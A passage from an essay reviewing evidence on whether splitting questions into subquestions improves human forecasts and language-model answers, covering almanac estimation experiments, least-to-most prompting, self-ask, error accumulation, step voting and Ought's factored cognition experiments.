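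This is good evidence for the module, but the module combined many techniques. Its later versions taught ten principles under the acronym CHAMPS KNOW, including using comparison classes (looking up how often similar events have happened), updating forecasts, using statistical models and knowing who holds power. Splitting the question into parts was not one of the ten. The closest training was a separate module in the first year, which taught forecasters to identify the main causal drivers and keep their probabilities consistent with each other. It improved accuracy about as much as the module on probability did, but it also covered assumptions, best and worst cases, and biases. Training also had an indirect effect, because trained forecasters revised their forecasts more often.

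In their book, Tetlock and Gardner make splitting questions the second of their "commandments" for forecasters. Kokotajlo found it hard to tell how much of Tetlock's advice comes from data and how much from interviews with superforecasters (the project's top 2%).

Two attempts to find out which habits mattered also left out decomposition. In the tournament's last year, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of the ten principles they had used, but there was no box for splitting the question. Chang and colleagues analyzed the ticks in 2016 and found that comparison classes were the only principle with a significant positive link to accuracy.

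Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, thought such self-reports unreliable and analyzed forecasters' written explanations instead. They trained a program to recognize comparison classes and used existing software to score how far each writer weighed conflicting considerations. Across 69,263 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, forecasters' accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with their use of comparison classes and 0.28 with their weighing of conflicting considerations. In a later tournament with 485 paid online workers, the correlations were 0.18 and 0.20. Giving more reasons for the same conclusion was a weaker sign of accuracy in that tournament (0.11), no better than the length of the explanation (0.12). The doubts about self-reports were justified, since the self-reports and the program's scores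 had a correlation of only 0.29.

Karvetski and colleagues did not look for decomposition in the explanations, so neither the training experiment nor the analyses of reasoning separated its effect from everything else good forecasters do. The findings are relevant to one evidence question, how often events of this kind happen. But the correlations don't show that asking this question made anyone more accurate, because better forecasters may simply be more likely to look up past cases.

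### Experiments on quantities

The direct tests of decomposition are older and mostly concern almanac facts. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students up to five problems, either whole or in parts. One problem was to estimate how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. The parts included the US population, average family size, the share of families with a camera and the number of packs each Polaroid owner used. Two of the researchers and another professor had written the parts without knowing the true answers.

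They scored each estimate by its error ratio, which is the larger of the estimate and the truth divided by the smaller. If the true value is 10, then 2 and 50 both have an error ratio of 5. Splitting gave a lower median error in 11 of 13 comparisons across three groups of students, and nine of those 11 differences were statistically significant. In one group, the median error ratio for the film problem was 21.1 for direct estimates and 2.1 for split ones. For the weight of tobacco that the US produced in 1969, 64% of all direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split estimates.

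Splitting the question made almost no difference to students' estimates of the number of American families, which they already knew to within a factor of 1.4. It made the most difference to their estimates of the number of postcards that Philadelphia schoolchildren had sent to a radio contest, but the two groups that split the question were still off by factors of 148 and 185.

*Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) attributes this pattern to people's poor feel for very large numbers, which leads them to guess something that sounds more reasonable but is far too small. The 1975 paper itself misprinted the number of postcards as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million, and other papers repeated the figure without question. Splitting the question lets people avoid estimating the large number directly, so MacGregor and Armstrong expected it to help only with quantities that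 are both extreme and uncertain.

In a reanalysis of data from a 1988 study by MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, splitting estimation questions into parts reduced the median error ratio from 99.3 to 3.0 for six large quantities about which people disagreed widely. For five smaller quantities with more agreement, it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3.

They then ran a new experiment with 280 people, who had answered advertisements in the University of Oregon's daily newspaper. Chance decided who got the whole question and who got the parts. Together they made 1,078 estimates on ten problems:

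| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct error ratio | Split error ratio | Direct ÷ split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.82 | 1.41 | 1.3 |
| Presidents | 41 | 1.23 | 1.35 | 0.9 |
| Argentine immigrants per year | 2,800 | 4.89 | 46.77 | 0.1 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.45 | 19.50 | 0.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.88 | 1.70 | 20 |
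| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.76 | 10.96 | 0.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 19.95 | 15.85 | 1.3 |
| Auto accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.33 | 1.86 | 50 |
| Pairs of men's pants made per year | 124 million | 17.38 | 10.00 | 1.7 |
| Bushels of wheat, world, per year | 4.2 billion | 45.71 | 6.92 | 6.6 |

Splitting was more accurate on five of the six large quantities and less accurate on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a median gain of 19.78 on the large quantities, which they call a roughly 20-fold improvement. They got this number by subtracting one error ratio from the other, but most people would take "20-fold" to mean that one had been divided by the other. Division, shown in the last column, gives improvement factors of 1.7 and 6.6 for the middle two of the six problems. That is still a useful gain, though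 only the results for area, accidents and wheat were statistically significant on their own.

The figure for auto accidents is also doubtful. A quarter of the split estimates were at or below about 1.2 million, a twentieth of the true number, and another quarter were at or above about 63 million. Those quartiles imply a typical error ratio of at least 2.7, so one of the published numbers must be wrong. The direct estimates would still have been much worse than the split ones.

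The harm on small quantities comes mainly from the question about Argentine immigrants, the only problem that splitting made significantly worse. The quantity was unfamiliar to people who estimated it directly. They rated their knowledge at 2.15 on a scale from 1 to 10, slightly lower than for wheat. The middle half of their estimates ran from about 2,000 to 20,000, a range that includes the true value of 2,800. The middle half of the split estimates ran from about 4,000 to 550,000, so at least three quarters of the split estimates were too high.

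MacGregor and Armstrong explain the failure by the spread of people's answers to the parts. Answers to each part of the immigrant problem varied as widely as answers to the whole, and the errors were not independent. This violates two assumptions of decomposition, that the parts are easier to estimate and that their errors do not line up. Splitting the problem widened the spread of answers from 1.00 to 2.14 orders of magnitude. By the variance formula, that increase would take between four and five equally uncertain parts if their errors were unrelated, and fewer if the errors ran in the same direction. The researchers had expected people to know one of the parts, the US population, but the median answer was off by a factor of nearly two.

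They made the same check on five other problems. Of the six problems in all, the parts were easier to estimate than the whole for the coin, the presidents and the wheat, and splitting improved the estimates for two of these and left the third about the same. The parts were no easier for the immigrants, the bank failures and *TV Guide*, and splitting made all three estimates worse. Splitting hurt the estimates of both *TV Guide*'s circulation, which is large, and the number of bank failures, which is small, so the difficulty of the parts predicts these results better than the size of the answer does, though six problems are too few to be sure.

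MacGregor and Armstrong suggest checking this in advance by asking roughly 20 people to estimate both the whole and the parts, then comparing the spread of their answers. The check doesn't require knowing the true value. Asking one language model 20 times would be much less informative, because its answers tend to share the same error.

### When people write their own subquestions

In most of these experiments, the researchers supplied the parts. A model that generates its own subquestions has a harder task, as does a forecaster following Tetlock and Gardner's advice. Armstrong and colleagues compared 11 people who split two problems themselves with 11 who received a ready-made split. Those who did their own splitting performed worse on both problems, but the differences were not statistically significant.

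People seem able to think of suitable subquestions. Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic (1989), in *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment*, trained people to build their own sequences of steps for checking an answer to an estimation problem, and found that they could learn to build complete and useful ones. However, even with good subquestions, getting a relevant fact wrong could seriously bias the estimate.

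*Divide and Conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) included a condition in which people made their own decomposition. Subjects gave a probability distribution for each quantity, which shows both their estimate and their uncertainty. Decomposition improved neither accuracy nor calibration, even though subjects were told the US population, which removed one source of error in the Oregon experiment. Subjects also said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole. Decomposition helps only when people estimate the parts more accurately, and evidently they don't always do so when the parts feel easier.

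Splitting a question might also do harm. The 2006 review that niplav quotes cites Goodwin and Wright, who point out that the parts can be more complex or less familiar than the whole, and that answering many of them is tiring. *On the Value of Synthetic Judgments* warns that people who split a problem dogmatically, at the expense of conceptual simplicity, may reach worse conclusions than they would unaided. Fatigue isn't a concern for a language model, but the model can still replace a familiar question with several obscure ones.

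People who receive the whole question may also split it in their heads. Armstrong and colleagues did not prevent this, and few participants in that group wrote down any calculations. If some did split the question, the measured difference between splitting and not splitting is too small.

### Probabilities and calibration

More accurate estimates need not come with more reliable confidence. MacGregor and Armstrong asked people for the probability that each estimate was within 10% of the truth. The averages were:

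| | Stated probability | Estimates within 10% of the truth | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.9% | 10.9% | 28.0 points |
| Split | 32.6% | 9.0% | 23.6 points |

Splitting reduced overconfidence by 4.4 percentage points, with the largest reduction where people felt most confident. It removed many enormous errors on the large quantities, but the share of estimates within 10% of the truth fell slightly. Calibration therefore improved only because people became less confident. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest that the extra work of answering the parts made people less sure. Even with splitting, people thought they were right more than three times as often as they were.

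Experiments on the probabilities of events have produced conflicting results. *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) studied 36 people making real forecasts, including some about compound events, which require more than one thing to happen. It combined each person's probabilities for the parts into a probability for the compound event and compared this with the person's direct forecast. The recomposed forecasts were no better than the direct ones in calibration or refinement.

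They also found that people did about as well on compound events as on simple ones when forecasting both directly, which makes this null result less surprising. If a compound event is no harder to forecast than one of its parts, there is little for splitting to improve.

Wright and colleagues had also expected people whose probabilities were logically consistent to forecast better, and found that consistency and forecasting accuracy were not closely related. Recomposition by formula makes the final probability agree with the parts, but it does not guarantee calibration, because a consistent set of probabilities can still be wrong.

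The clearest gain for probabilities came from breaking them into conditional cases. In *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher asked business students 32 general knowledge questions more than once. The students' recomposed probabilities changed less between attempts than their direct ones, and scored better on a quadratic measure similar to the Brier score.

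Part of the gain came from less extreme probabilities. Suppose a student would say directly that a statement is 95% likely to be true. The same student might give the statement a 98% chance if a related event happened and 75% if it did not, and give the event itself a 60% chance. The formula then gives 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 89%. This lower probability is an improvement if the student is overconfident, but the same change would worsen the calibration of a student whose direct probabilities were already too cautious. The score also combines calibration with refinement, so a better score alone doesn't show that the students became better at telling true statements from false ones.

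Hora, Dodd and Hora (1993) also studied probability distributions over quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong cite their results as further support, because splitting gave more accurate estimates for three quantities of at least eight digits, including the sales of a drugstore chain in Hawaii. So experiments that ask for distributions differ on whether splitting improves accuracy, and the size of the quantity may be part of the reason.

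### Why some experiments found a gain and others did not

One difference is the size of the errors in the direct answers. A direct guess at a large quantity can be a hundred times too small, and splitting the question has helped most where it removed errors of this kind. An ordinary probability leaves much less room for improvement. Someone who says 35% when the right figure is 20% is off by less than a factor of two, and three slightly wrong parts can easily produce an error that large.

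Very small probabilities are more like large quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong give the example of the chance that an American will die of botulism in the next year, about one in 100 million. Most people couldn't guess that directly, but they might get much closer by estimating the number of cases and the share that are fatal. The experiments on probabilities described here did not test this.

How a question is split may also matter. Wright and colleagues found no benefit from recomposing compound events, while the business students improved when they averaged conditional cases. This difference matches the error calculations, and *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that products are especially sensitive to correlated errors. But one experiment used real forecasts and the other used general knowledge questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

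Another difference is whether a formula or a person combines the parts. *Structuring as an Aid to Performance in Base-Rate Problems* (Lichtenstein and MacGregor, 1984) comes closest to testing this. In these problems, people have to combine evidence about a particular case with the base rate, which is how common something is in general, and they usually ignore the base rate. Some students listed the relevant factors before answering, some received a step-by-step method for calculating the answer, and others worked through a tutorial.

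Students who listed factors did no better than a control group that received no help. Students given the step-by-step method did better on the first problem, but no better than the control group on a second problem, which they had to solve without the method. The tutorial worked best, though only 42% of answers to the first problem and 31% to the second were within 0.10 of the correct probability. Arithmetic mistakes were common.

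For these problems, then, people had to know how to combine the right considerations as well as identify them. Even a formula may not help, since Wright and colleagues used one and found no gain. Forecasters who Fermi-ize a geopolitical question usually weigh the parts by judgment, as the students who listed factors did. The analogy is imperfect because a base-rate problem has a correct formula that students can learn, and many geopolitical questions have none.

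An experiment on forecasters would be fairly simple to run. niplav calculates that four people, dividing 70 forecasts among them and spending 20 minutes on each, could compare multiplied probabilities with direct ones in under six hours. Seventy forecasts would probably be too few to detect an improvement as small as the 6 to 12% that the Good Judgment Project got from its training.

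## Least-to-most prompting and self-ask: answering subquestions in order

In the base-rate experiment, students who listed the relevant factors did no better than students without help, because they still had to combine the factors. Answering subquestions in order partly avoids this difficulty because each answer is used in the next question, which leaves little to combine at the end.

In 2022, researchers turned this idea into two methods for language models, least-to-most prompting and self-ask. The established alternative was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model imitates a few step-by-step solutions included in the prompt. Both new methods helped the models of the time. Developers have since trained models to write long reasoning before they answer, and these models often split problems without being told to. Recent tests mostly show that explicit decomposition prompts no longer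 make such models more accurate.

### Least-to-most prompting

Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took the name from a teaching technique in which a student learns a skill through a progressive series of prompts. The method works as follows:

1. The model receives some examples of problems split into subquestions, followed by the new problem. It replies with a list of subquestions, each building on the ones before.
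2. A second prompt shows the model how to solve subquestions and ends with the first one on the list. The model answers it.
3. A program adds this question and answer to the prompt, followed by the next subquestion, and repeats this until the list is finished.
4. The original problem comes last, and the model's answer to it is the final answer.

One of their example problems says that four years ago Kody was half as old as Mohamed, who is now twice 30, and asks how old Kody is. The subquestions are how old Mohamed is now (60), how old Mohamed was four years ago (56) and how old Kody was then (28). Given these answers, the original question only requires adding four to 28, which gives 32.

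Zhou and colleagues compared the method with chain-of-thought prompting on code-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3:

| Task | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, commands with long outputs | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| Joining the last letters of 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Joining the last letters of 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, problems with 2 steps | 76.7% | 74.5% |
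| GSM8K, problems with 5 or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |
| GSM8K, all problems, with the best prompts | 68.6% | 68.0% |

The largest gain was on SCAN, a test in which the model translates commands into actions. "Look thrice after jump", for example, becomes one jump followed by three looks. The researchers used SCAN's length split, where the test commands require longer action sequences than the training commands. Both methods used the same 14 examples of translated commands, and least-to-most prompting added eight that showed how to split a long command into short ones.

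Splitting helps so much here because the wording of a command makes it easy to divide, and the researchers chose the 14 examples to cover everything the pieces can mean. The model therefore never has to translate anything much harder than what it has already seen. It got only 13 test commands wrong. In six, it misapplied "twice" or "thrice" after the word "around", and in the other seven it read "after" as "and".

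GSM8K is a set of school math word problems. Chain-of-thought prompting already makes the model write out its working on these, so least-to-most prompting adds only a list of subquestions at the start. The example in the prompt had two steps, and least-to-most prompting helped mainly on problems that needed at least five. With better examples written from GSM8K's training problems, it had no advantage over chain-of-thought prompting.

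Most of the remaining failures occurred because the model didn't find the right subquestions. Zhou and colleagues report that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had missed once a person wrote the subquestions for it. The parts were easy enough to satisfy P1, but the model's own list often didn't cover the problem, which P3 requires. They also found that examples of splitting mathematics problems did not teach the model to split a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", so someone has to write new examples for that kind of question.

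### Self-ask and the compositionality gap

Press and colleagues introduced self-ask in 2022. The model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and then decides whether to write another. Suppose the question is what year the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born. The model would first write "Who wrote the book?" and answer "John Boyne", then write "When was John Boyne born?" and answer "1971", which is also the final answer. Because the model writes the second question after answering the first, it can use John Boyne's name instead of "the author", which it would have to use if it planned all the subquestions in advance.

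The method addresses a failure that Press and colleagues called the compositionality gap. A model may correctly answer who wrote a book and when that person was born, yet give the wrong year when asked when the book's author was born. To measure the gap, researchers ask the two simple questions and the combined question separately. Among the cases where the model gets both simple questions right, the gap is the share where it gets the combined question wrong. If a model answers both simple questions correctly for 100 books but the combined question correctly for only 60 of them, the gap is 40%.

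Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap in GPT-3 models, using questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic facts, and found that it did not shrink as the models got larger. On Bamboogle, one of their question sets, self-ask was about 11 percentage points more accurate than chain-of-thought prompting.

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) repeated the measurement on newer models with four kinds of two-step question, including authors' birth years and the Spanish translation of a word's opposite. The gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, but the 405-billion-parameter version did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. Models that reason before answering had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, and DeepSeek-R1 had 31%, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3.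 This fits the idea that writing down the intermediate answer helps, although the models in each pair may differ in other ways.

A model doesn't always need the intermediate answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it in the internal activity of a small Llama model while it answered combined questions correctly. When the model translated the opposite of a word into Spanish, they could usually detect the opposite before the translation appeared, but when it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director's name. Written subquestions may therefore replace a shortcut that already works.

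Self-ask also makes it easy to add a search engine. Because the model marks its follow-up questions, a program can send each one to the search engine and insert the result as the answer. This replaces a fact the model may have recalled incorrectly with a published one. Search supplies facts the model lacks, while splitting the question helps it use facts it already has. A gain from self-ask with search is therefore evidence for splitting only if the model answering directly can search too.

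*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) extended the use of tools to every kind of subquestion. Each subquestion goes to a separate prompt with its own examples, or to a program such as a document search, and a prompt can split its subquestion further. GPT-3 was bad at finding, say, the fourth letter of a word, so one prompt listed the letters with their positions and another picked out the fourth. Anyone who finds a weak prompt or program can improve it without changing the others.

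### Models trained to reason

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Asking the Right Questions*, tested least-to-most prompting on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They ran every method 20 times on each of the 100 difficult competition mathematics problems in BeyondAIME. The model solved 69.8% without help and 64.2% with least-to-most prompting. With two related methods, it solved 60.7% when it wrote a plan first and 58.6% when it first recalled a similar problem.

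A different kind of subquestion did help slightly. Hu and colleagues had the model invent an easier related problem, such as a special case, solve it in a separate call, and then attempt the original using that solution. This raised accuracy to 72.8%, close to the 73.2% reached by having the model revise its own first solution. The invented problems varied greatly in quality, and many made the model less accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest that some were misleading, and that others were so hard that the model solved them incorrectly, which led to errors on the original problem.

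In *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,433 questions that require several facts, from six existing datasets, without access to search. The models answered directly, answered with all the subquestions in view, or answered the subquestions in separate calls that did not show the original question. The researchers checked every subquestion by hand, so bad subquestions cannot explain the results.

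Smaller models often became much more accurate. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy rose from 31.7% to 58.5% when it saw the subquestions. However, the direct prompt required an answer in one step, so part of the gain may have come from writing anything before answering. For GPT-5.1 and two Gemini 2.5 models, showing the subquestions raised accuracy in 8 of 18 model-dataset combinations and lowered it in 10. Separate calls lowered it in 16 of the 18. Together with Hu and colleagues' result, this suggests that strong models gain little from correct subquestions and can lose accuracy when they have to write their own.

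Older prompting methods show a similar pattern. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that Mathstral, a small model specialized in mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems when the prompt contained only the problem, and at most 74.2% when it also contained solved examples from the dataset. They think imitating the style of the examples interfered with the model's mathematical reasoning. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a reasoning prompt that is more restrictive than chain-of-thought prompting. It scored higher than chain-of-thought on GPT-4o, by 97% to 93% on 100 problems, but lower on GPT-5. Neither experiment involved subquestions, so they support only the broader point that strong models need less guidance.

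However, *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) tested two-step questions in several languages and found that in up to 18% of cases, models answered both subquestions correctly but still got the whole question wrong. Leading the model through the subquestions worked better than telling it to think step by step.

### How mistakes accumulate

Answering in order has an obvious weakness, which is that a wrong answer early on can spoil everything after it. If each step is correct with probability p, then a sequence of n steps contains no mistakes with probability

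P(all n steps correct) = pⁿ

The product here is the chance that the reasoning contains no mistakes, whatever the question is about. For the Sentencing Bill, the similar formula for a chain of conditions gave the forecast itself.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, state the two assumptions behind it. Every step has the same chance of being correct, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. The number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s is then ln(s) / ln(p). Small differences in accuracy per step have large effects:

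| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | Steps until success falls below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% | 693 |

A model that is right on 99% of steps and repairs half of its mistakes can go about twice as far as one that repairs none, to roughly 138 steps. The formula also gives too low a success rate if mistakes are concentrated in certain problems. Suppose a model never errs on half of the problems and is right 80% of the time per step on the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 90%, but it completes five steps correctly in 66% of problems, rather than the 59% the formula gives.

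The formula closely fits the chain-of-thought results on GSM8K for problems with two to four steps. An accuracy of 87.6% per step would give 76.7%, 67.2% and 58.9%, and Zhou and colleagues measured 76.7%, 67.3% and 59.4%. For five steps the formula gives 52%, but the measured accuracy on problems with five or more steps was only 39%, about what the formula gives for seven. Some of those problems have more than five steps, and the individual steps may also be harder.

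Another possible reason is that one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number attached. Each turn they named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but by turn 15 even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

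To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the model made a new mistake. Very large models were nearly perfect when the history was correct, so the length of the conversation did not cause their failures, but wrong answers in the history still lowered their accuracy. The researchers suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a history full of mistakes with more mistakes.

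Least-to-most prompting and self-ask both deliberately keep earlier answers in the context, so a wrong subanswer can give the next step a false starting point and also make a new mistake more likely. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, hiding the history reduced the second effect, which is one argument for answering subquestions without shared context. Telling models to check their own answers did not fully remove that effect.

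This effect may be largely absent in reasoning models. Qwen3 models with thinking mode switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. The experiment doesn't show whether this is because their training rewards success at the task or because they don't see their reasoning from earlier turns. Reasoning also lets a model do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy, which by the formula implies about one uncorrected mistake in 10,000 steps.

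### Voting on every step

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took splitting to an extreme in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which one moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves, so even a model that gets 99.9% of moves right has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

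They gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new position. A program repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. It also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. The system completed all the moves without error.

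If the correct answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong answer, a lead of k votes selects the correct one with probability

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)ᵏ)

If p is 90%, a lead of three votes makes a step 99.9% reliable, but a task of a million moves needs much higher reliability at each step. If p is 99%, the chance of completing the whole task without error is only 34% with a lead of three, but 99% with a lead of four. If p is 99.9%, a lead of three is enough for a 99.9% chance. The extra computation is modest, because at such accuracies most steps need only as many answers as the required lead.

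Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. If the correct answer has a probability of only 40%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces its chance of winning to 23%. For voting to help, the mistakes must also be largely random. Meyerson and colleagues had the model answer 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and no step was wrong both times. The Fermi problems did not meet this condition, because a model made much the same error every time. Even on the Towers of Hanoi, one move took 18 rounds of voting.

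The method thus needs steps that people can specify in advance and whose answers a program can compare. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to decide what to ask. They counted answers as the same vote only if they matched exactly. Because they knew the correct move for every position, they could measure the error rate beforehand and use it to choose how many votes ahead an answer had to be. They acknowledge that an ordinary program can solve the puzzle and that the method still has to be extended to problems where the model must find the steps itself, although a first attempt, on multiplying large numbers, was promising.

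A question such as how long the House of Lords will spend on a bill meets few of these conditions. It has no agreed list of steps, and nobody can look up the correct answer in time to measure the error rate. If one call gives a probability of 30% and another gives 35%, the difference is not an error that voting can correct.

### Correct answers and reliable confidence

These experiments used tasks with one right answer and scored models mainly on how often they found it, which shows whether a method improves accuracy but almost nothing about calibration. The formula for accumulated mistakes gives a rough standard for calibration. If a model is 95% sure of each of five independent steps, and any mistake would spoil the result, it should be about 77% sure of the final answer. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues tested whether models meet this standard.

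*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) compared four ways of prompting reasoning models, including a plain request for an answer with a confidence level and a prompt that led the model through several steps. The choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration.

Madhwal and colleagues found a use for subquestions that does not depend on improving accuracy. When a model's direct answer conflicted with the one it reached through subquestions, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. Checking for such conflicts detected errors better than the standard uncertainty measures they tried. The comparison therefore offers some refinement but no calibration, because a conflict does not give the probability that the direct answer is wrong.

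Forecasting differs even more from these tasks. A subanswer of 34% for the Lords is not simply right or wrong, so p^n does not apply, and a forecast can be somewhat too high without any identifiable mistake. The improvement from 16% to 99.7% on SCAN is therefore no reason to expect better probabilities for the Sentencing Bill.

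## Factored cognition: answering subquestions in isolation

Least-to-most prompting shows the model its earlier answers, so one mistake can lead to others. Factored cognition instead gives each subquestion to a separate worker, a person or a model, who sees neither the original question nor the other workers' notes. Isolation has made language models harder to mislead but usually somewhat less accurate, because a subquestion may leave out information the worker needs.

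### A tree of small questions

The nonprofit Ought studied how to use machine learning for careful reasoning. Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In 15 minutes with a computer you can look up facts and do calculations, but you can't learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Now suppose you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that you get their answers immediately. You could answer much harder questions. Ought asks what the group could do if each copy could also delegate to 100 copies, and so on.

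The result is a tree of questions. A small one for the Sentencing Bill might look like this:

- Will the Sentencing Bill receive Royal Assent by 31 December 2025?
  - If a bill reaches the Lords on 30 October and needs three days in committee, when could it have its third reading?
    - What gaps do the Lords normally leave between stages?
    - How many weeks do the Lords usually take to hold three committee days on one bill?
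  - How long do the two Houses usually take to settle a disagreement over a bill?

The worker who looks up the gaps between stages doesn't need to know that the Sentencing Bill exists. The worker who asked for the third reading date combines the answers to the two subquestions below it, and the worker at the top makes the forecast from two short replies.

Factored cognition relies on the hypothesis that people or models can make hard judgments by combining small ones that need no wider context. If this is true, isolating the workers who answer the subquestions has two advantages. It stops errors and biases from spreading through shared text, since a worker who doesn't know what answer the others expect can't adjust a subanswer to fit it. It also makes each step easier to check, because everything the worker saw fits on a page.

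The first advantage matters for language models because, as Sinha and colleagues found, mistakes in a shared history lead to more mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also measured this effect from one step to the next. But a wrong subanswer can still mislead its recipient.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification, intended for tasks too complicated for people to demonstrate or judge directly. The method combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for the hard problem. It worked in algorithmic environments, but this is only weak evidence that it would work on questions with no known algorithm.

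### Ought's experiments with people

In *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, Goldhaber and Evans describe an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. Each of 103 programmers had ten minutes to work on a mathematical programming problem before passing their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. The group started 40 problems and solved four. In the longest chain, none of the 41 programmers fixed a bug in one line of code, probably because ten minutes was too short to find it.

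One participant recalled that reading the earlier notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The participant made the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This supports the idea that subtasks should be self-contained, but the relay was a poor test of isolation because every player could see the original problem. Many problems also had only a few players, and Goldhaber and Evans think practice might have improved the results.

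*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) came closer to true isolation. An expert read a movie review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to be valid. One step tested whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim, and each of the others tested whether some quotes supported one subclaim. The researchers accepted a claim only if the judges considered every step likely to be valid.

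Judges who saw only the claim, without any argument, were at chance. With the full arguments, which had about four steps on average, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 100% | 55% |
| The claim with quotes | 36% | 82% | 65% |
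| The claim with subclaims and quotes | 42% | 91% | 69% |

The researchers chose the rule for accepting a step separately for each row, after seeing the data, so these figures are too favorable. Accuracy was 55% even with the claim alone. Three other rules gave accuracies from 55 to 67%, while rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The results show that isolated judges can catch some bad arguments, but not that longer arguments work better than short ones.

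The method was so sensitive to the rule because judges disagreed widely about the same step. When every step must pass, this disagreement causes more true claims to be rejected. If the judges accept each valid step 85% of the time, independently, a true claim with four steps passes only 52% of the time.

Some errors came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the quotes, the reviewer called them "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim, but the full review made clear that they were immature adults, one of them a college graduate. The evidence that they were adults was too scattered to fit in a short quote. The reverse also happened, when a review showed that a film was good but no single sentence stated it.

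Ought's staff wrote the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited small trees. The researcher Wei Dai, commenting on Evans (2020), *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, thought the results were not very conclusive and could not find a later update.

### Can hard problems be divided?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks ordinary businesses already provide strong evidence against factored cognition. A business owner knows what a contract should achieve, and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects that an owner who is also an expert in contracts would write a much better one than the two could write together. Companies have had strong incentives to solve this problem for centuries, and in Wentworth's view they still have no good general solution.

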